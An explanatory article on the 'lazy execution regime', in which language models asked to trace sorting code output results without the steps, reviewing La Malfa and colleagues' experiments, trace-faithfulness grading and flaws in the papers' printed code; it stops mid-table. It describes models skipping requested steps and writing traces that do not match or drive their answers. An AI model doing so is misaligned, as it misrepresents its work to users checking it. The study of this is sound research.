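# The lazy execution regime: language models that skip the steps when asked to trace code

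## What is a language model asked to do when it is told to trace code?

The lazy execution regime is a pattern in how large language models respond when told to simulate a computer program. Typically, a user gives the model the Python code of a sorting routine and a list of 40 numbers in random order, and tells it to simulate the code. A computer running the routine would take hundreds of small steps to sort the list. The model prints the sorted list without the steps, although it writes more for shorter lists. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) observed this in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and named it in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*. The term refers to the range of inputs on which a model gives the result with few or none of the steps. The visible sign is that the output gets shorter as the input gets longer.

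To see what is missing from such an answer, readers need some background on how a language model generates text and what running the code would have involved.

### Predicting text and running code

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. La Malfa and colleagues define a model as a function ψ: V\* → P(V), where V is the vocabulary (a finite set of tokens), V\* is the set of all sequences of those tokens, and P(V) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. The model takes in the text so far and gives every token a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Most current language models generate text this way, according to course notes from Calvin University.

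Any task for a language model has to take the form of text to continue. In an example from Stanford University teaching material, the string contains a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the answer is whatever the model predicts should follow. A request to simulate a program works the same way. The string contains an instruction, some code and an input, and the model continues from there. The model doesn't have to write out the steps before the result, so if the code sorts a list, it can give the sorted list immediately.

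Users can make the steps more likely by asking for them, for instance with the phrase "think step by step". The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. It can help the model reach the answer, because each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explains why this should matter for programs. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model does a fixed amount of computation before producing a token, however hard the problem is. A model that writes 200 tokens of working has had 200 further runs by the time it reaches the answer, and it can look up earlier intermediate values in its own text.

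An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It executes a line of code, updates the values in memory and moves to whichever line the program specifies next. Researchers use its output as the ground truth when they check a model's answer. La Malfa and colleagues write Ω(p) for the interpreter's output on a program p, and they measure accuracy as the share of programs on which the model's answer equals Ω(p). The models they tested had no access to an interpreter, so code simulation here means predicting what a program does by generating text alone. Because this measure compares only final outputs, a sorted list on its own gets the same score as a complete simulation that ends in that list.

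Ordinary training gives a model only indirect practice at tracing code. The model usually learns to predict code like any other text, from left to right and top to bottom. *CWM* (2025), which presents a Meta model trained on records of running programs, argues that this is not enough, since a programmer has to know what code does as well as what it looks like. A survey, *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), also argues that next-token prediction does not explicitly encode information about execution. A model may still learn some of that information, because programs often appear online next to their outputs and explanations of how they work.

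### A trace, worked in full

A trace is the ordered list of states that a program passes through during a run. Nye and colleagues define it as a sequence that alternates between each executed line of source code and the values of the local variables after that line. *Debugging code world models* (2026) also includes the program's current position in the code in the state, which matters in loops, where the same line runs many times.

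Bubble sort makes a convenient example. It walks through a list comparing each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. At the end of the first pass the largest number has reached the last place, so the second pass can stop one place earlier, and so on. On the list [5, 2, 4, 1] the run looks like this:

| Pass | Numbers compared | Swap | List afterwards |
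|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 2 | yes | [2, 5, 4, 1] |
| 1 | 5 and 4 | yes | [2, 4, 5, 1] |
| 1 | 5 and 1 | yes | [2, 4, 1, 5] |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | no | [2, 4, 1, 5] |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | yes | [2, 1, 4, 5] |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | yes | [1, 2, 4, 5] |

That makes six comparisons and five swaps. The comparison of 2 and 4 doesn't change the list, but the program still performs it, so an accurate trace has to include it.

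The table already leaves out some steps. A line-by-line record in the style of Nye and colleagues also includes every return to the head of a loop. For a plain Python bubble sort of four numbers, that record has 28 lines inside the function. How much to write down is partly a matter of convention. The traces that Meta used to train CWM replace any variable that has not changed since the previous step with an ellipsis. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training on traces that another model had rewritten as plain-language explanations. Meta's team also made plain-language traces, and saw it as an advantage that they can skip uninteresting parts such as repeated logic inside a loop. A short trace can therefore be a legitimate summary, and its length alone does not show how much of the program a model has worked through.

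### How the work grows

On a list of n numbers, the first pass of bubble sort makes n − 1 comparisons, the second makes n − 2, and the last makes one, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. The plain version makes that many whatever order the numbers start in. An "adaptive" version stops after any pass without a swap, so it needs only n − 1 comparisons for a list that is already in order.

The number of comparisons grows more slowly in merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. A list of n numbers can be halved about log₂ n times, and the merges at each level need fewer than n comparisons in total, so the overall number grows roughly as n log n.

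| Numbers in the list, and in the answer | Comparisons, plain bubble sort | Comparisons, merge sort (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 |
| 20 | 190 | 69 |
| 30 | 435 | 119 |
| 40 | 780 | 177 |

Sorting 40 numbers instead of 10 makes the answer four times as long, but it multiplies the comparisons in bubble sort by about 17 and the upper limit for merge sort by about seven. Bubble sort makes 4.5 comparisons for each number in the answer at length 10, and 19.5 at length 40.

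The text of a trace grows even faster, because each state contains the list, which is also longer. For 40 numbers in random order, the line-by-line record of bubble sort is about 2,000 lines long. Writing out the whole list at every line would take about 80,000 numbers, compared with 40 for the answer alone. There are usually a little under 400 swaps, so writing the list only after each swap would still take more than 15,000 numbers.

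### Scratchpads

Having language models write out program states goes back to 2021 work by Nye and colleagues. Earlier researchers had asked models for a program's output directly and got poor results, even when the same models could write working code for the task. Nye and colleagues had the model write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. For a sum such as 29 + 57, the scratchpad holds the digits and carries of long addition, and for a Python function it holds the trace. One of their example functions doubles its argument while a counter runs down from 2 to 0. When the function is called on 6, the argument goes from 6 to 12 to 24, and the trace records the argument and the counter at every line.

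The test used a model with about 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and short artificial programs. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model got 11% of the programs right when it predicted outputs directly and 26.5% when it wrote traces, though the second figure includes correct results given under the wrong variable name. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised the two figures to 20% and 41.5%.

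On programs written by people, the benefit of the scratchpad depended on how much tracing data the model was trained on. After fine-tuning on only 374 tasks, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of test tasks, compared with 10.3% for direct prediction. Nye and colleagues then added traces of about 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated, along with two other large collections of code, and the scratchpad model reached 26.6%. These percentages cover only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fit within the 512 tokens the model could generate, so trace length was already a practical constraint in 2021.

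Nye and colleagues also scored the traces separately from the outputs. After the small round of training, the scratchpad model gave the correct output on 24.6% of individual test examples but a fully correct trace on only 6.7%. Most of its correct outputs therefore followed a trace with at least one error. With the largest training set, the gap nearly closed, at 46.0% for outputs and 41.9% for traces. A model that writes steps before its answer may therefore not be writing the program's steps, though training can substantially reduce this problem.

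### One function, many procedures

A correct output can follow incorrect steps, or no steps, because a program's output contains little information about how the program produced it. Abelson and Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, in the online edition from Source Academy, uses square roots to explain the difference between describing a result and describing how to compute it. In mathematics, the square root of x is the number y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x. This definition is enough to check a proposed answer, but it gives almost no help in finding one. One procedure for finding it is to start with a guess, average it with x divided by the guess, and repeat. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The textbook calls the first kind of description "what is" and the second "how to".

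For sorting, the "what is" part is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before, in order. Every correct sorting routine computes this input-output function, but the procedures have little else in common. Selection sort looks for the smallest remaining number and moves it to the front. It also makes six comparisons on [5, 2, 4, 1], but its first swap exchanges the 5 and the 1, which puts the list in order, so it never passes through [2, 4, 5, 1] or most of the other states in the bubble sort table. Merge sort sorts the two halves into [2, 5] and [1, 4] and then combines them, using five comparisons in all.

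La Malfa and colleagues used eight sorting routines: insertion sort, selection sort, two versions of bubble sort, quicksort, merge sort, Timsort and heapsort. Given the same list, an interpreter would return the same answer for all eight but produce a different trace for each. Somebody who recognises any of them as a sorting routine can give the answer without reading the rest of the code. The group's follow-up paper, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), describes lazy execution as a model solving the task correctly without following the instructions in the prompt.

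How far a model has departed from its instructions depends on how the prompt is worded. The prompt in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) is very explicit. It tells the model that it is an interpreter, gives formal rules for each kind of statement, and asks for a step-by-step execution trace. Some of the prompts in La Malfa and colleagues' 2024 paper are looser. They tell the model to simulate a function, think step by step, and then reply with the output, but they don't specify which steps to include. The paper's sample prompt for programs with loops tells the model to execute the function and reply with only the solution, so a model that gives just the result has done what the user requested.

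## What did the experiment that named the lazy execution regime find?

GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted lists of 40 numbers accurately while writing much less than it wrote for shorter lists. Sorting is the last of six sets of tests in the paper, which La Malfa and colleagues posted in January 2024 and revised in June. The paper's evidence for lazy execution is one figure and a few sentences about it.

### The setup

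The group generated its own small programs for most of the paper, so a model is unlikely to have seen these exact programs before. The simplest add, subtract and copy a handful of variables line by line, and the most demanding have loops nested up to nine deep. The sorting tests instead use well-known routines whose code is all over the internet.

Each of the eight routines has an iterative version, which uses loops, and a recursive version, in which a function calls itself on a smaller part of the problem, making 16 programs in total. The group tested them on random lists of 10, 20, 30 and 40 whole numbers between 0 and 100.

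La Malfa and colleagues also disguised the routines. In the code in their appendix, the main function is always named `main`, and any helper functions have names such as `f1` and `f2`. Every `main` takes the list and a number that can stand for its length, even in versions of bubble sort that never use the length. The disguise is fairly weak, though. The recursive quicksort has a variable called `pivot`, the usual word for the number around which quicksort divides a list, and the recursive heapsort has one called `heap_size`. A programmer would recognise the routines from these names, or just from the arrangement of the loops, and a model trained on public code might too.

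The sample prompt for the sorting tests starts with "Simulate this Python code", followed by the routine and an instruction to "Think step by step and then reply with the correct result" for a given list.

The group used the 0613 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should give nearly the same output. Differences between repeated runs therefore come mainly from the random lists.

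There were three runs of 30 experiments each. The description is ambiguous, but if this means 90 lists for every program at every length, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 5,760 answers in total. Even with 90 answers per data point, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between two routines or two lengths could be due to chance.

### Which lists the model sorted correctly

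La Malfa and colleagues found that the model did better on common routines, such as insertion sort and quicksort. On less common ones, it traced the expected execution but got the answer wrong even for short lists.

All 16 programs return the same sorted list, so GPT-3.5-Turbo would have scored about the same on all of them if it had ignored the code and simply sorted the numbers. Because its scores differed between routines, the code evidently affected its output, though this doesn't mean that the model was executing it.

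Two other findings suggest that it often wasn't. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the routine's complexity, meaning how fast its number of steps grows, and with the length of the list. A model that really worked through the steps should show both effects clearly, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, the group uses a formula for this kind of situation. If a program has k independent parts, and the model gets each part wrong with probability δ, it gets the whole program right with probability (1 − δ)^k.

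The formula can be applied to sorting by treating each comparison as a part. Suppose a model gets one comparison in 1,000 wrong and never recovers from a mistake. Using the numbers of comparisons for plain bubble sort and the upper limits for merge sort, its accuracy would be:

| Numbers in the list | Plain bubble sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 83% | 93% |
| 30 | 65% | 89% |
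| 40 | 46% | 84% |

These figures are an illustration, since a real model's mistakes are not independent and some may cancel out. The decline could also be too small to notice in a very reliable model. A model that made one mistake in 100,000 comparisons would still sort more than 99% of 40-number lists correctly by bubble sort. But it would be odd for a model that reliable to fail on short lists whenever the routine was less familiar. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the weak correlation with complexity supports the hypothesis that the model was not simulating the procedure.

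In the same paper's tests with nested loops, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B (an open model from Meta) fell steeply as complexity increased. The largest drop was for programs beyond quadratic, where the number of steps grows faster than the square of the input size. According to the abstract, a routine's complexity directly affects a model's ability to simulate it. The nested-loop results support this, but the sorting results mostly don't. One likely reason is that a model can recognise a sorting task and produce the answer without simulating the routine, which is much harder with an arbitrary set of loops. The range of complexity may also matter, because the sorting routines are at most quadratic on average and the sharpest decline for loops came beyond that point.

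### The fall in tokens

GPT-3.5-Turbo was highly accurate on 40 numbers, but the group found evidence that it wasn't simulating the long runs. The number of tokens it generated was "considerably smaller" for long lists than for shorter ones. In the figure caption, the group describes the model as switching to a regime where it "no longer simulates but just outputs the ordered sequence".

The answer itself gets longer with the list, so for the total length to fall, the model must have cut something else, such as steps, explanations or comments on the code. The group suggests that a long list makes the sorting task more obvious to the model.

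The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper plots token counts and accuracies without giving exact values in the text. It also gives no coefficients for the correlations it calls weak. For individual outputs, the group refers readers to the logs in its code repository. "Considerably smaller" could mean a fall of a third, after which plenty of working might remain, or a fall of nine tenths, which would suggest rather different behaviour.

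The word "accurate" is similarly vague, and a later observation by the same group makes it harder to interpret. In the 2025 follow-up, La Malfa and colleagues write that models often get standard routines such as bubble sort wrong on long lists with repeated numbers. In their example, a model given a list with four 58s returns only three. But in this experiment, with numbers picked at random from 0 to 100, about 37% of 10-number lists contain at least one repeat, as do 87% of 20-number lists and practically all 40-number lists. If repeats often caused errors, the model should have made quite a few at length 40. Both statements can be true if "accurate" means something like 70%, or if only numbers that appear three or four times cause trouble, but the text doesn't include enough detail to tell.

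The term's meaning also changed between the two papers. The 2025 definition doesn't mention length and requires a correct answer. It would therefore include a correct answer to a 10-number list given without steps, even though that wouldn't show the switch described in the 2024 caption. It would also exclude a wrong answer to a 40-number list given without steps, which fits the caption. In the 2025 paper, La Malfa and colleagues also write that models "can decide" not to follow the prompt, which goes beyond the evidence because the experiment measured only what the model wrote.

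### Other models

The lazy execution finding comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo alone. La Malfa and colleagues focused on this model because it gave "the most interesting findings", and put their sorting results for GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B in an appendix.

According to the appendix, GPT-4 did not show lazy execution on longer lists and kept simulating the routines. It is unclear which model this was, because the text refers to GPT-4 but the caption to the results refers to GPT-4-Turbo, a separate OpenAI model. In either case, the more capable model wrote out the steps and the less capable one left them out, so lazy execution on sorting did not simply appear as models improved. Writing out the steps did not necessarily help GPT-4, either. Its sorting accuracy fell with Chain of Simulation, a prompt with firmer instructions to trace the code.

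GPT-4 did skip steps on other tasks. On straight-line programs, most of the models' errors were in outputs that gave only the final result. For GPT-4, the figure was more than 95% of cases, according to a footnote. On deeply nested loops, the group found from its logs that GPT-4 often guessed the result correctly by matching patterns instead of working through the loops. Whether a model skipped steps, and whether this hurt its accuracy, depended on the program. GPT-3.5-Turbo's short outputs on long lists, for example, were highly accurate.

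Llama-3-70B sorted badly, and La Malfa and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that it generally "does not understand the underlying task is sorting". Yet the same model was among the best at straight-line programs, where it had to follow instructions one at a time. If it was better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at following instructions but much worse at sorting, then success on the sorting tests probably depended heavily on recognising the task. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two models differ in many ways and the group ran Llama-3-70B at a slightly higher temperature of 0.1.

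The 2025 paper contradicts itself about these two models. In the main text, La Malfa and colleagues write that "the same trends affect GPT-4 and Llama-3" and refer readers to the appendix, but in the captions there they write that GPT-4 does not suffer from lazy execution and that Llama-3-70B is a poor simulator of sorting routines. "Trends" may refer only to the accuracy findings, such as better results on familiar routines. That reading might work for GPT-4, but it doesn't fit well with a model that does badly at sorting in general. The captions are more specific and appear beside the results, so they are the better guide. Going by them, neither paper documents lazy execution on sorting in any model except GPT-3.5-Turbo.

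The follow-up also tested two newer models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, in a different experiment. La Malfa and colleagues paired each sorting program with a problem in ordinary language, such as finding the third-heaviest object in a group, and varied the number of items. GPT-4 and GPT-4o unexpectedly did better on the sorting programs as the lists got longer. Llama-3.1-405B's performance on both kinds of problem changed steadily in one direction.

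Better accuracy on longer lists is hard to explain if a model is executing every step. It would make sense if the model traced short lists with some errors and sorted long ones directly. But the group reports only accuracy for this experiment, not token counts, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o wrote less as the lists grew. For GPT-4, this explanation also conflicts with the appendix.

### Weak points in the design

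Four list lengths are too few to show where the model changed its behaviour, or whether there was a definite point at all. The group identifies the regime with "long inputs" and specifically mentions length 40. That was the longest length it tested, so the experiment can't show whether output would have stayed short or accuracy would have held up at 50 or 100 numbers.

Total or average output could have fallen because GPT-3.5-Turbo shortened all its traces a little, or because it gave full traces for some lists and bare answers for others. A plot of totals or averages would also look much the same whether the model switched to bare answers, as the caption describes and the word "regime" suggests, or gave them gradually more often. Comparing overall accuracy with overall output length also doesn't establish that the shortest outputs were the correct ones. The individual outputs would show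 whether they were, and the group did examine its logs, but the paper doesn't break down correct and incorrect answers by length.

The group also did not publish any score for the traces. Its statement that the model traced the expected execution on less common routines is based on reading the outputs. It did not report how many traces were complete, how many contained a wrong state, or how many followed a different sorting routine from the one in the prompt. These counts matter because short lists are the baseline for the whole finding. If the model's traces of 10-number lists were already unfaithful to the code, then the behavior it stopped at length 40 was not really simulation.

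The group could also have run a simple control by asking the model to sort the same lists without any code. If accuracy and output length on 40-number lists had been about the same with and without the code, that would have been good evidence that the code no longer made any difference.

The 2025 paper appears to present the 2024 data on GPT-3.5-Turbo again, so it isn't an independent check. Its account of that model repeats the earlier findings nearly word for word, with the same list lengths, the same number of runs and an almost identical figure caption. No other group appears to have published a replication.

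### Problems in the printed code

Another difficulty is that the code for several routines in the appendices doesn't match its label or doesn't behave as the group's classification implies. The table compares the average growth in steps that La Malfa and colleagues list for each routine with what the printed code contains. The duplicate selection sort comes from the 2025 appendix, which they also released through the University of Leeds.

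| Routine | Listed growth | Discrepancy in the printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | n² | Recursive version is identical to selection sort |
| Selection sort | n² | Iterative version is identical to bubble sort (2025) |
| Bubble sort | n² | |
| Adaptive bubble sort | n² | |
| Quicksort | n log n | Iterative version calls a helper function that is missing |
| Merge sort | n log n | |
| Timsort | n log n | Iterative version merges nothing until the list has more than 32 numbers |
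| Heapsort | n log n | |

These may be copying mistakes in the appendices that never affected the prompts. The missing quicksort helper suggests this, because the code as printed would fail with an error, and the group needed working code to obtain its ground truth. The recursive quicksort has a helper with the same name and arguments, so whoever prepared the appendix may have left out the second copy. The duplicated sorts are harder to assess because they run and return sorted lists, so someone checking only the outputs wouldn't notice the wrong label.

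If the prompts did contain the duplicates, the finding about familiar routines would be less certain. Insertion sort is one of the group's two examples of a standard routine with high accuracy, but the recursive results labeled insertion sort would be for selection sort. Any difference between the recursive results for the two labels would then come only from the different random lists.

The Timsort problem concerns complexity instead. Timsort sorts short stretches of the list by insertion and then merges them. In the iterative version, each stretch is 32 numbers long. Lists of 10, 20 and 30 numbers fit within a single stretch, so the program is just an insertion sort for them, and its steps grow with the square of the length. At 40 numbers, it sorts the first 32 and the last eight separately and merges the results. The recursive version divides the list into stretches that are already in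 order and merges them one by one into a growing list. On random lists these stretches are mostly very short, so the work again grows roughly with the square of the length. On lists this short, both Timsort programs therefore belong with the quadratic routines rather than the n log n ones, and grouping them wrongly would weaken any correlation between complexity and accuracy.

These problems affect the fall in tokens less, because that result comes from comparing the same program at different lengths. A mislabeled program is still the same program at 10 numbers and at 40.

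## How can one tell from the output that steps were skipped?

A short reply suggests missing steps, but how short is too short depends on the program. The simplest check is to work out the minimum length of a complete trace and compare the reply with it. If the reply is long enough, the next check is whether its states match those the program passes through. Some wrong answers can also be evidence of skipped steps, because a correct run of the code could not produce them.

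### How long would a complete trace be?

The length of a trace depends on how often the model writes out the list. In their Chain of Simulation prompt, La Malfa and colleagues instruct the model to "Report the trace of the program at the end of each iteration". Bubble sort has nested loops, so an iteration could mean a single comparison or a whole pass, and writing the list once per pass makes the trace much shorter. The group's bubble sort makes n passes over a list of n numbers, although the last pass makes no comparisons. Writing the list after each pass takes n² numbers, while the answer alone takes n.

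Merge sort needs less text because the group's iterative version merges stretches of one number, then two, then four, and so on, which takes only four rounds for 10 numbers and six for 40.

| Numbers in the list | Answer alone | Bubble sort, list after each pass | Merge sort, list after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 150 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 240 |

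A model could use a shorter format and record only the position of each swap. For bubble sort on a random list, that takes about 22 numbers at length 10 and 390 at length 40. It could also record only the number that each pass moves to the end, which takes n numbers for a list of length n. But those numbers are the sorted list in reverse, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had traced the passes or just written the answer backwards.

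In all these formats, a longer list has a longer trace. If a model's replies get shorter as the list grows, they can't contain the full trace in the same format at both lengths. Suppose its reply for 10 numbers gives the list after each of the 10 bubble sort passes, which is 100 numbers in all. A shorter reply for 40 numbers has room for at most two complete lists, the answer and one of the 39 lists that should come before it.

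The model could have saved space on the longer list by cutting explanations or writing the list less often, but only if it had written far more than it needed to on the short one. To fit a full set of 40 lists into a reply no longer than the one for 10 numbers, it would need to have written at least 16 times the minimum on the short list. Even writing the list after every comparison takes only 450 numbers at length 10, which is enough for just 11 lists of 40 numbers.

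The drop in tokens that the group found in GPT-3.5-Turbo's sorting is therefore good evidence of missing steps, at least for routines like bubble sort. Exact token counts for each routine would make the evidence stronger. A full bubble sort trace for 40 numbers in this format contains 1,600 numbers, which come to roughly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens with commas and spaces, depending on how the model splits up text. A 600-token reply could not be a full trace, however long the model's other replies were. But it could be a full merge sort trace, so each routine needs its own threshold.

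### Comparing the written steps with the real ones

Even a long reply may not contain a trace. To check, a grader runs the same program on the same input in an interpreter, records the states, and compares them with those in the reply. The grader notes what share of the recorded states the reply includes, where the reply first differs from the record, and whether its answer follows from the last state it lists.

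The following reply is a constructed example, not the output of a real model. The task is to simulate bubble sort on [7, 3, 9, 2, 8, 4].

> After the first pass, the list is [3, 7, 2, 8, 4, 9]. Continuing in the same way, we get the sorted list [2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9].

An interpreter would give these states, leaving out the empty last pass:

| Pass | List after the pass | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
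| 1 | [3, 7, 2, 8, 4, 9] | yes |
| 2 | [3, 2, 7, 4, 8, 9] | no |
| 3 | [2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9] | only as the final answer |
| 4 | no change | no |
| 5 | no change | no |

Apart from the answer, the reply includes only one of the five states. That state is correct, so the first departure is a gap at pass 2, not a mistake. A grader should record gaps and mistakes separately, because leaving steps out is different behavior from getting them wrong. The answer is also more than one step away from the last written state. One more pass would give [3, 2, 7, 4, 8, 9], and sorting the list from the written state takes two passes and four swaps.

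A mistake in the written steps can reveal more than a missing step. Suppose another reply writes out every pass but misses the swap of 8 and 4 in pass 2, so it gives [3, 2, 7, 8, 4, 9] as the list at the end of that pass. The later passes stop before they reach the 4, so a model that continued correctly from there would finish with [2, 3, 7, 8, 4, 9]. If the reply ends with the sorted list anyway, its answer did not come from following the written steps. The grader has to check each list against the right point in the run, because [3, 2, 7, 8, 4, 9] also occurs in a correct run, halfway through pass 2.

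Comparing the reply with other sorting routines can also help show whether the model followed one of those instead. On the same input, selection sort's first swap gives [2, 3, 9, 7, 8, 4], which bubble sort never reaches. Insertion sort's first change gives [3, 7, 9, 2, 8, 4], which bubble sort also reaches after one swap, so a grader would need more than one state to tell these two sorts apart.

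La Malfa and colleagues print a real GPT-4 reply with the opposite problem to the constructed one. Its answer follows from its trace, but both are wrong. The task is to find the final value of `a4` after 20 lines of arithmetic on five variables. The last line that changes `a4` copies `a3` into it when `a3` is 20, so the correct answer is 20. GPT-4 correctly traces `a3` from 10 to 20, but continues past that line to 21 and 22, and answers 22. The 21 is also wrong as a value of `a3`, which should be 1 at that point. GPT-4 adds 1, the starting value of `a1`, although an earlier line has changed `a1` to −19.

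This kind of grading checks whether the written steps match the program's real steps, which is half of what researchers mean by trace faithfulness. The other half is whether the answer depends on the written steps. A mistake in the trace that doesn't affect the answer shows that the answer doesn't depend on them, but if the trace is correct, the only way to test this is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes.

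### Answers that correct steps could not produce

Sometimes the answer alone shows that the model did not run the code correctly. Bubble sort, for example, only swaps neighbours in a list, so the list always contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Programmers call a property like this, which stays true throughout a run, an invariant. If a number is missing from the answer, the model did not carry out the swaps correctly.

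In an example from La Malfa and colleagues, a model received the code for bubble sort and a list of 30 numbers, including four 58s. It returned 29 numbers in perfect order, omitting one 58 but keeping both 6s and both 34s. The description names both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it is unclear which model produced this output.

The answer therefore didn't come from a correct series of swaps, but the model may still have written a trace. Writing the list after each of 30 passes means copying 900 numbers, and if the model dropped the 58 once, it would be missing from every later list. A model that dropped one number in 1,000 would have about a 59% chance of losing at least one. A grader with the full reply could look for the first list with 29 numbers. If it appeared partway through the trace, the likely cause would be careless copying. If every list before the answer had 30 numbers, the model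 probably didn't copy the answer from the trace. The paper prints only the input and the final list, so readers can't tell which happened.

The group thinks the model skips one of the four 58s because repeated values are improbable text, and a sequence with four 58s is very unlikely given what the model has already written. OpenAI's presence penalty setting makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, but the group had set it to zero. The explanation is plausible, and it fits with the pairs of 6s and 34s surviving, since a run of four equal numbers is more unusual than a pair. It is still a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by looking at the probability the model gave to a fourth 58. It also applies equally well to a model that was copying a trace and one that went straight to the answer, so it doesn't help show whether steps were skipped.

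Other invariants apply to the steps themselves. After two passes of bubble sort, the two largest numbers must be in the last two places, so the second list in any correct trace of this example ends in 92, 93. A grader can check that without running the program. But the right invariant depends on the routine. The group's iterative insertion sort moves larger numbers to the right before it puts the new number in place, so when it sorts [5, 2] the list is briefly [5, 5]. A correct line-by-line trace of that program would show the 2 missing and an extra 5.

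### Fewer tokens on nested loops

La Malfa and colleagues also used token counts to support their view that GPT-4 was matching patterns on deeply nested loops. They totaled the tokens that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B generated over 30 experiments at each level of complexity. The totals were similar for the simplest programs, but GPT-4 wrote less than Llama-3-70B when complexity was more than quadratic. The researchers report that GPT-4 was still more accurate on nested loops "by a solid margin". They conclude that it computed the results without unrolling the loops, while Llama-3-70B tried to execute each instruction in turn.

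One of the group's sample programs shows how this is possible. It has three nested loops, each repeating five times. The outer loop adds 2 to a variable that starts at 0, five times in all. The middle loop subtracts 1 from a variable that starts at 2, 25 times in all. The inner loop changes the sign of a variable that starts at −1, 125 times in all. (The printed code gives this last variable two names, evidently by mistake.) The function returns the sum of the three variables.

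A full trace has 155 updates. Simple arithmetic gives the three values as 0 + 10 = 10, 2 − 25 = −23, and 1, because an odd number of sign changes turns −1 into 1. The function returns −12. A model that uses this shortcut can write the answer in three lines and is less likely to make a mistake than one that writes out all 155 updates.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about Llama-3-70B. The group's deepest programs have nine nested loops, and with five repetitions per loop the innermost line runs almost two million times. Neither model could have written all of that out, so Llama-3-70B must have left out most of the steps too. Its higher totals might mean that it attempted more steps, that it was wordier, or that it got stuck repeating itself in a few replies, which would greatly increase the total.

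The prompt may also have contributed. The sample prompt for nested loops asks for only the solution, but an illustration in the main text begins with "Simulate the following program". If the models received the first version, GPT-4's replies could have been short because it was better at following instructions. But then it should also have written less than Llama-3-70B on the simple programs, where their totals were about the same. GPT-4 may still have followed the instruction more closely when the alternative was a very long reply. The prompts and logs in the group's code repository should show which wording the models received.

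### When length is misleading

A long reply can skip as many steps as a short one. In an appendix, La Malfa and colleagues contrast two replies about functions with five separate loops that each run ten times. The first reply only lists five results, and they label it a wrong, implicit simulation. The second goes through the function loop by loop in more than 200 words, and they label it a correct, explicit simulation.

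However, the long reply gives only the starting values and the value at the end of each loop. It omits the 45 values in between, so it shows hardly more of the run than the bare list does. It also gets the last loop wrong. That loop multiplies 1 by −2 ten times, which makes 1,024, but the model wrote −1,024. The short reply contains nearly the same error, with −1 instead of 1 after ten multiplications by −1. Both models got the sign wrong in a part of the run that they hadn't written out. Only the short reply looks lazy by token count, but both leave out the steps that would have helped.

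Replies can also be short because they break off. In their 2025 review of wrong answers, La Malfa and colleagues found that the step-by-step reasoning often stopped midway, "likely due to internal length constraints or confusion". Some of these replies had no final answer, which makes them different from lazy execution, but counting tokens does not separate them from it. The review also describes replies very close to the constructed bubble sort reply. On problems about people exchanging goods, GPT-4o sometimes stopped tracing partway through the exchanges and gave a final answer.

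Some programs finish early on some lists, but this can't explain much of the fall in GPT-3.5-Turbo's output, because the group used random lists. Adaptive bubble sort makes only one pass over a list that is already in order, so a complete trace for 40 sorted numbers is a single list, as short as the answer. According to the group's table of complexities, insertion sort and Timsort can also finish in a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. On 40 random numbers, however, adaptive bubble sort makes about 34 passes on average, and writing the list after each one takes more than 1,300 numbers.

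In other programs, some lines have no effect on the answer. Only two of the 20 lines in GPT-4's `a4` problem matter: the one that doubles `a3` and the one that copies it into `a4`. La Malfa and colleagues call these two lines the critical path. A short reply that worked through only the critical path would contain everything needed to get the answer, so it would count as skipping steps only if the prompt had asked for every line.

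Skipped steps are harder to detect in newer reasoning models, because providers often hide the chain of thought or show users only a summary. Such a model might trace the code carefully for thousands of tokens and then show only a sorted list. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no separate hidden reasoning, so its visible reply was everything it generated. Some providers report how many hidden tokens a model used, which is enough for the length check. But a grader can't compare states without seeing them, and a summary may leave out steps that the model wrote.

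## What does the model do instead of running the code?

La Malfa and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised the code as a sorting routine and sorted the numbers without following it. Public code that compares two numbers in a list and swaps them inside a double loop is usually a sort, so the model is likely to output a sorted list whatever the details of the loops. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that transformers, the kind of neural network behind these models, tend to output ordered sequences.

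For this to work, the model needs another way to sort. It probably can't run bubble sort internally, because even with the passes overlapping as much as possible, sorting 40 numbers takes a chain of 77 comparisons, each of which depends on the one before. The model has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute the first number of its answer, which is the smallest and may not reach the front of the list until the last pass. But other sorting methods need very few sequential steps.

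### Sorting by counting

A number's place in a sorted list depends only on how many numbers are smaller than it. For the list [5, 2, 4, 1], counting places from 0:

| Number | Smaller numbers in the list | Place in the sorted list |
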